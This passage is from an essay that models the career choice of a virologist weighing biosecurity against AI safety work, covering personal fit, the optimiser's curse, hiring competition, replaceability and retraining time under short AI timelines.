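Here *s* is the spread of the logarithm and e is about 2.72. Suppose the median gap is 3 and the virologist is uncertain only about the impact of AI safety, with an *s* of 1.5. She then sees about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is between 0.7 and 13. The multiplier is e^1.125, or 3.1, so the expected gap is about 9. If she is equally uncertain about both causes, both expected values rise by the same factor and *G* stays at 3. If she is uncertain only about pandemic prevention, *G* falls to about 1.

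An *s* of 1.5 isn't extreme. Denkenberger and colleagues thought that doubling AI safety research might remove between 0.1% and 10% of the risk. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is in that range, that uncertainty alone gives an *s* of 1.4. But estimates of how much of the biological risk people could remove are also uncertain, so *G* is probably well below 9. With an *s* of 1.5 for AI safety and 1 for pandemic prevention, *G* is 5.6.

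By this reasoning, if the median gap is 3 and only the impact of AI safety is uncertain, the virologist should leave, because her *R* of 4 is well below 9. That choice can be uncomfortable, because she also thinks there is a 58% chance that the true gap is smaller than 4, in which case she would do more good by staying. The case for leaving depends on a minority of possibilities in which AI safety work is extraordinarily valuable.

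Her own fit is also uncertain, mostly in AI safety. If her fit there is lognormally distributed with a median of 0.5, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, her expected fit is about 0.69, which lowers her *R* from 4 to 2.9.

### Moving a large estimate towards the average

That calculation assumes her range for *G* is fair, but the optimiser's curse may have inflated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the top-ranked option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They recommended moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and called this "disciplined skepticism".

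GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) illustrates the correction with beer ratings. BeerAdvocate rates each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with ten five-star reviews therefore gets 4.33, halfway between its own score and the average. With a hundred such reviews, it would get nearly 5.

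For a gap between causes, we can do the same with logarithms:

ln (adjusted gap) = *w* × ln (estimated gap) + (1 − *w*) × ln (starting guess)

The weight *w* depends on the spread of true gaps relative to the spread of errors in estimating them. If the two spreads are equal, *w* is 0.5, so an estimate of 100 becomes 10 when the starting guess is that the two causes are equally good. If the errors are twice as widely spread as the true gaps, *w* is 0.2. If they are half as widely spread, it is 0.8.

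| Estimated gap | Adjusted gap if *w* = 0.8 | Adjusted gap if *w* = 0.5 | Adjusted gap if *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 | 2.5 |

The correction shrinks large gaps the most, and these are the gaps most likely to override fit. With a *w* of 0.5, the virologist's *G* of 5 becomes 2.2, slightly below the 2.4 she gets by adjusting her fit for weak evidence.

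In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal tested this correction on simulated charities. Half had reliable estimates and half had estimates with errors spread four times as widely, but the two groups were equally good on average. The charity with the highest estimate came from the unreliable group 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Always picking the reliable charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that AI safety research may look better than causes with stronger evidence for the same reason.

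However, pandemic prevention also lacks reliable estimates, since there have been no trials on extinction from either risk. titotal points out that the weight depends on the ratio of the two spreads, so an uncertain cause deserves no extra correction if its true value also varies more. Errors that affect both causes equally, such as a mistaken view of how much future generations matter, cancel out of *G*.

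The starting guess is even harder to justify, because nobody knows the average gap between existential risks the way BeerAdvocate knows the average score of its beers. In an essay written partly in 2014, Brian Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in expected cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and that those in the same field probably differ by less than about five times. One of his reasons is that each charity has several effects. In his example, one charity is 1,000 times as good as another at its main aim, but only 147 times as good once he counts three side effects of each.

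People also move between causes. Tomasik argues that if 5% of the people who join one cause later move to a better one, recruiting for the first is worth at least about 5% as much as recruiting for the second. If 5% of biosecurity recruits later move to AI safety, then *G* for a recruiter can't be much above 20, even if biosecurity work itself is worthless.

These are reasons to start from a small gap, but not necessarily from 1. If the virologist's starting guess were 3, giving half weight to an estimate of 100 would produce 17 instead of 10.

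The correction also depends on using logarithms. In a GiveWell example that uses ordinary bell curves, a larger estimate can end up smaller after correction. The starting guess is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 10 that could easily be wrong by 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 that could easily be wrong by 100 becomes about 0.01. With logarithms, a larger estimate always leaves a larger gap. One comment on *How much do you believe your results* suggests that errors may be roughly proportional to the size of the effect. If so, logarithms are the better choice, because a twofold error is the same size on a logarithmic scale whether the true gap is 3 or 300.

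The virologist should make this correction before she calculates the expected gap, because combining an estimate with a starting guess also reduces her uncertainty. Suppose only the impact of AI safety is uncertain, she estimates the gap at 3, and both the errors and the true gaps have a spread of 1.5. The correction lowers the median gap to 1.7 and the spread to about 1.1. Accounting for the remaining uncertainty multiplies the median by 1.8, which brings *G* back to 3.

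The two adjustments cancel here because her starting guess has a median of 1. That guess has such a wide spread that it implies an expected gap of about 3 before she looks at any evidence. If she instead starts by expecting the two causes to do equal good on average, *G* is 1.7.

### Where fit decides

For people with no head start, fit should often decide which cause they choose when *G* is below about 2. Up to that limit, around a quarter or more of them would do more good in the other cause, if σ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and they know their own *R*. If their forecasts have a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth, the limit drops to about 1.4.

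Fit may determine the choice when *G* is between 2 and 10, but only for people with specific evidence that they would do much better in one cause than the other. A general sense of being a "biology person" isn't enough. When *G* is above 10, fit rarely determines the choice. A head start multiplies both limits by its size, so for a specialist with a head start of 4, fit often determines the choice up to a *G* of about 8 and rarely does above 40.

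Personal fit therefore matters across the range of 1 to 4 for the gap between AI safety and pandemic prevention. Someone who thinks the risk from biology is only 0.2%, which gives a gap (*G*) of 18, should usually ignore fit unless they are already an accomplished specialist.

To see which assumption matters most, we can start from the first row of the first table with a *G* of 3, where 14% of people should choose the other cause, and change one number at a time:

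| What changes | Range | Share who should choose the other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Head start from experience | 1 to 10 | 14% to 89% |
| *G* | 1 to 10 | 50% to 1% |
| Spread of fit, σ | 0.4 to 1.3 | 0.3% to 20% |
| Correlation between causes, ρ | 0 to 0.8 | 22% to 4% |
| Accuracy of people's forecasts of *R* | Perfect to a correlation of 0.4 | 14% to 0.3% |

The head start matters most, followed by *G*. Doubling the head start has the same effect as halving *G*, so a specialist can learn as much from finding out what her experience is worth in each field as from studying the risks. A new graduate has little or no head start to measure, so she should begin with *G*.

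The model assumes that performance varies equally in both fields. If σ were 1.2 in AI safety and 0.8 in biosecurity, a few exceptional performers would raise the average in AI safety and leave the typical entrant further below it. The share who should choose biosecurity despite a *G* of 3 would rise from 14% to about 25%. In Autor's version, if abilities in the two fields are closely related and performance varies much more in one, the people who belong in the other can be below average at both. So the fact that the virologist isn't outstanding in biosecurity is not enough reason for her to leave it.

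The model also leaves out donations. Anyone can give to AI safety, however unsuited they are to working on it, so a person's fit for it is never quite zero. If an average AI safety worker did as much good as $200,000 in donations a year, someone who could give $20,000 a year would have a fit for AI safety of at least 0.1. If their fit for biosecurity were 2, their *R* would be at most 20.

A log-normal distribution has no negative values, so it leaves out people who do more harm than good in a job. In reply to Dickens, Robert Wiblin warned that people badly suited to their work can easily do harm, especially in existential risk. He added that a field full of such people would struggle to make progress, become demoralised and put others off joining. Suppose the virologist has a 90% chance of a fit of 0.5 in AI safety and a 10% chance of setting the field back by as much as two average workers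 contribute. Her expected fit is then 0.25 and her *R* is 8, so she should stay in biosecurity even if *G* is 5.

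## How hiring, replacement and retraining change the comparison

The virologist already has a job in biosecurity but would have to compete for one in AI safety, which the comparison so far has ignored. She is therefore choosing between staying in biosecurity and trying to enter AI safety. Trying takes time and may fail, and she could lose her current job in the process.

### What an attempt is worth

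Suppose someone would be equally good in both fields and has a *G* of 5. They expect their work to matter for five more years, would spend one of those years trying to move into AI safety, and have a 30% chance of getting in. Staying produces 5 units of good, one for each year. If the attempt succeeds, four years in AI safety produce 20 units. If failure leaves them with nothing useful to do, trying is worth 6 units on average (0.3 × 20), or 1.2 times as much as staying. If they can return to their old field for the remaining four years after failing, trying is worth 8.8 units (6 + 0.7 × 4), or about 1.8 times as much as staying.

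The general formula is

value of trying ÷ value of staying = *t* × (*p* × *G* ÷ *R* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *t* is the share of useful time left after the attempt, *p* is the chance of getting in, and *b* is the share of their old output that people recover if they go back. Trying is worthwhile when the result is above 1, so *G* ÷ *R* has to be at least this large:

| Cost of the attempt | 30% chance of entry | 10% chance | 3% chance |
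|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the remaining time, keeping the old job | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| One year of five, with a full return | 1.8 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| One year of five, returning at half the old output | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| One year of five, with no return | 4.2 | 12.5 | 42 |

If trying took no time or money and she kept her job, the threshold would be 1 whatever her chance of success. A low chance of success is therefore a reason to limit what she gives up to try, rather than to rule out applying.

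For the research post, the virologist's *G* of 5 and *R* of 4 give a quotient of 1.25. Resigning for a year to try for it would be worth only 0.86 times as much as staying, even if her group took her back. For the operations job, *R* is 2, so the quotient is 2.5, and trying for it would be worth 1.16 times as much as staying. That figure would fall to 0.88 if someone else were running her group by then and she returned at half her old output.

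She would do better to apply before resigning. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to the MATS training programme, including a three-hour work test. Ten applications of that length would take a little over 2% of five working years, roughly the loss in the first row.

### A model of resigning to search

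*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the more expensive kind of attempt. Alice is a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for an AI safety job. She stops looking if she gets an offer, and returns to her old job if the six months run out first.

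To decide whether to start, she needs to estimate how much she loses per year while searching, how many suitable jobs appear per year, and how much better a new job would be than her old one. The last figure combines pay, donations and good done, all in dollars. She also needs a discount rate, which is high if she thinks her work will matter for only a few years. Her break-even chance of success per application is then

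(yearly loss while searching × discount rate) ÷ (openings per year × yearly benefit of the new job)

Suppose a job seeker loses $50,000 a year while searching, finds 24 openings a year, uses a discount rate of one-third, and would gain $70,000 a year from a new job. She breaks even if each application has a 1% chance of leading to an offer. At that rate, she has only about an 11% chance of an offer within six months, so a search can be worth making even when it will probably fail. Having more savings doesn't change the break-even chance, because each extra month of searching has the same expected gain and loss.

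Alice's incentives may differ from what is best for everyone. According to the essay, she should keep applying as long as each application adds at least $690 to the yearly benefit she expects, while the field as a whole would benefit most if people stopped once an application adds less than $18,000. The second figure counts a full year of the donations she gives up while searching, but she would search for only six months. That one-time loss of $9,000 is equivalent to about $3,000 a year at a discount rate of one-third, so the field's threshold should be about four times hers, rather than 26 times.

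The essay also accounts for the person Alice would displace. If a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, success in a crowded contest is a sign that Alice may be one of them. But such a contest can attract far too many people. In one example, about 178,000 people would choose to apply when the best number is about 11,600.

The essay concludes that someone like Alice should usually donate instead. To justify resigning, she would need strong evidence both that a few applicants are far better than the others and that she is one of them. The essay makes this argument less strongly for people early in their careers, who have less to lose. It also recommends applying for a few jobs before resigning, and treating a funder's refusal to pay for a career change as a reason not to resign.

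Alice's present job does no direct good in the model, so the main loss from leaving it for an unpaid job search is the donations she would have made. The virologist would also give up months of useful work in biosecurity, which makes an unpaid search harder to justify. She is more likely than Alice to find that the relevant alternative to switching is staying in her current job rather than donating.

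### How many people apply

The virologist needs a realistic estimate of her chance of getting into AI safety. In *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, an unsuccessful applicant reports that AI safety organisations usually cite 400–700 applications per job in their rejection emails. *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications.

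Training programmes are also selective. Pivotal, which runs research fellowships, accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. SPAR, another mentored research programme, accepted around 18% in the round that one applicant, yeedrag, described. Yeedrag first received a rejection by mistake and got in only after two mentors asked what had happened.

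Jobs elsewhere in effective altruism attract many applicants too. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) wrote that she had applied for about 25 jobs across several causes, and that most of the jobs drew 300–400 applicants. One drew over 1,200, though a commenter thought at least 800 of those applications were probably hopeless or automated. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that five of its hiring rounds had each attracted 91 to 137 people.

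If every applicant had an equal chance, someone who applied for 25 jobs with 400 applicants each would have about a 6% chance of at least one offer. With 100 applicants per job, the chance would be 22%. The 30% in the opening example requires a chance of about one in 70 per application. These figures assume that the outcomes of applications are independent, but several employers may reject someone for the same reason, such as lack of experience. The chance of an offer can also be much higher than this for a strong candidate and close to zero for a weak one.

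### Which jobs are hard to fill

Organisations can struggle to hire even when many people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on the subject, lists shortages of senior researchers who can mentor others, research managers, experienced operations staff and people who understand both policy and technology. Only about 30–60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. Anecdotal evidence suggests that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, hardly any of whom meet the employer's requirements.

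The supply of junior researchers is much larger. According to the review's forecast, 2,000–2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 full-time workers counted in AI safety in September 2025. Some people may complete more than one programme, but the field would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of the fellows.

In 23 interviews with research leads, hiring managers and funders in late 2025, MATS found one reason for the mismatch. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so employers look for people who need little supervision. They especially trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. This puts the virologist at a disadvantage, because although she can get excellent references, they would come from people AI safety employers have probably never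 met.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is more encouraging for people from other fields. Employers told BlueDot that a strong record elsewhere could make up for a lack of AI safety experience, provided the applicant cared about AI risk and could work independently from the start. BlueDot thinks the biggest barrier for capable people is unfamiliarity with the field, and recommends its own free 30-hour course to address this.

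Some employers may still misjudge an unfamiliar career. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* with over 20 years in public health had heard several people say that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly face new problems with too little information or money. The virologist might have to make the same case to employers.

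Todd's claim that people can enter operations, communications or policy within a couple of months is compatible with all this, because he was describing how quickly a move can happen, not how often it succeeds. In his interview with Qureshi, he said that METR, which evaluates AI systems, had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. Even at two a quarter, finishing them all would take almost four years.

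*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes its author's fast entry into the field with a great deal of help. The author had been involved for four months and had a place on a six-month fellowship that provided a mentor and introductions. The author couldn't imagine moving into this kind of work from outside the community without a similar opportunity. The review also warns that experienced business managers can find the move extremely difficult.

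The evidence from biosecurity is mostly about shortages, not the number of applicants per job. Chris Bakerlee of Coefficient Giving writes in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* that the field particularly lacks people who can take charge of a project and finish it. Only about ten people work full-time on preventing mirror life, so he thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on policy in their country within months. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* estimates that fewer than 30 people may work specifically on defences for use if prevention fails.

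Both sources were written to recruit people. A shortage of project leaders doesn't mean that ordinary applicants will find jobs easily. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* describes the field as geared towards mid-career and senior staff, with research programmes limited mainly by mentors' time. A new graduate could therefore face much the same obstacle in either field. The virologist, by contrast, is already one of the senior people whom biosecurity organisations struggle to recruit.

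### What happens if someone else takes the job

Replaceability reduces the direct gain from getting a job. Suppose the virologist would do 5 units of good in an AI safety post and the next candidate would do 80% as well, or 4 units. Hiring her adds 1 unit directly, and if the other candidate would do 1 unit of good in another job, the total gain is 2 units. The net gain is this total minus the loss from her leaving biosecurity, which also depends on who would replace her there.

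The 80% figure is plausible for a job with many applicants. If applicants' abilities follow an exponential distribution, the best of 100 applicants is on average 5.2 times as good as the average applicant, and the second best is 4.2 times as good, or 81% as good as the best. With 400 applicants, the second best is 85% as good as the best. But if ability has a much heavier tail, so that people with four times the ability are 16 times rarer, the second best is only about half as good as the best, however many people apply.

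A commenter on Ball's essay cited a survey in which people at effective altruist organisations valued the gap between their first and second choices for a role at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Another commenter took the survey to imply a gap of about a third of the job's total value, but thought this much too high. Respondents had seen their first choice at work and could only imagine the second, and repeating the same hiring process might have put a different candidate first.

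Replaceability makes exceptional fit more important and average fit less so. In this table, an average worker does 1 unit of good and the runner-up would do 0.8:

| Fit of the person hired | Direct gain | Gain if the runner-up does 0.5 units elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Doubling fit from 1 to 2 doubles the work done but makes the direct gain six times as large. If the runner-up has useful work elsewhere, the total gain includes that work, and the same improvement in fit makes it only 2.4 times as large. People who are far better than the runner-up have a strong reason to take the job. For someone of average fit, much of the benefit of taking it comes from what the runner-up does next.

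The gain is larger if the job would otherwise stay empty. Suppose an average person takes a five-year post that would have been vacant for the first year and then filled by someone 80% as good. They add 1 unit in the first year and 0.2 in each of the other four, for a total of 1.8 units, compared with 1 unit if the replacement could have started immediately. The gain may be even larger for Bakerlee's projects if nobody else is ready to lead them.

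The hiring process can also change her view of her own fit. A person with a fit of 0.5 is unlikely to beat hundreds of competent applicants, so an offer would suggest that she had underestimated herself. In an earlier example, her fit for AI safety was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If she had a 30% chance of an offer with a fit of 0.9 and a 3% chance with a fit of 0.1, an offer would raise the probability that her fit is 0.9 to 91%. Her expected fit would rise from 0.5 to 0.83, and her *R* would fall from 4 to 2.4. With *G* at 5, she should then take the job if replaceability affects both posts equally. She can therefore apply even while her best estimate favours staying, and decide whether to move once she has an offer.

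### When there is little time to retrain

Learning a new job takes a larger share of a career if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives soon. Even if the virologist were certain to get an AI safety post, she would produce little while learning it. If *T* is the number of years in which her work can matter and *y* is the number she loses to retraining, moving is better only when

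*G* ÷ *R* > *T* ÷ (*T* − *y*)

| Useful years left | Required *G* ÷ *R* with two years of retraining | Required *G* ÷ *R* with three months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | No gap is large enough | 1.1 |

So a short deadline is a strong argument for using existing skills only if the new job takes a long time to learn. It may rule out retraining as a machine learning researcher but matter little to a manager who can start after three months. If the virologist could work at half her eventual rate during two years of retraining, she would lose only one year's output, and the required quotient with five years left would fall from 1.7 to 1.25.

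She doesn't know how many useful years of work she has left. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* forecasts that the period when people can cause a biological catastrophe but lack adequate defences will fall within the next 3–15 years. Suppose she thinks three and fifteen useful years are equally likely in both fields. Two years of retraining would leave her with one year or thirteen, an average of seven, compared with an average of nine if she stays. *G* ÷ *R* then has to be above about 1.3. The long scenario affects this result more because it contains more years of work, but that would change if each year of work mattered more in the short scenario.

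### AI tools and the value of technical skill

AI research tools could shorten retraining and make some technical skills less important. Teams at some leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had changed completely in three years. They were moving towards AI agents that build whole software features on their own.

The organisations MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who create new research directions would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. If they are right, the virologist's experience in choosing research questions could stay valuable longer than any programming she learned now, unless AI also becomes good at choosing them.

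These are employers' predictions, and nobody knows how accurate they will be. A commenter who asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up was told that MATS hadn't specifically checked.

The tools could make the virologist's *R* smaller or larger. If AI agents gave everyone the expertise she lacks, her fit for AI safety would rise from 0.5 to 1.25, the level of her general abilities, and her *R* would fall from 4 to 1.6. But the tools may help experienced people more. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers could recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accepted it. If the tools tripled the average worker's output but raised hers by only half, her fit for AI safety would fall to 0.25 and her *R* would rise to 8.

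Similar tools could reduce the value of her specialist knowledge in biosecurity. If they removed that advantage as well as her handicap in AI safety, her *R* would fall to 1 and even a small *G* would decide her choice of field. She should therefore be cautious about a career plan that relies on keeping a technical lead in either field for many years.

MATS collected impressions rather than measurements, so its interviews can't show how much AI tools help strong and weak researchers, or whether the tools make people's abilities in two fields more alike. The interviews were also about AI safety, so they give little evidence about whether an AI agent could run the virologist's group or persuade a health official to act on its warning.
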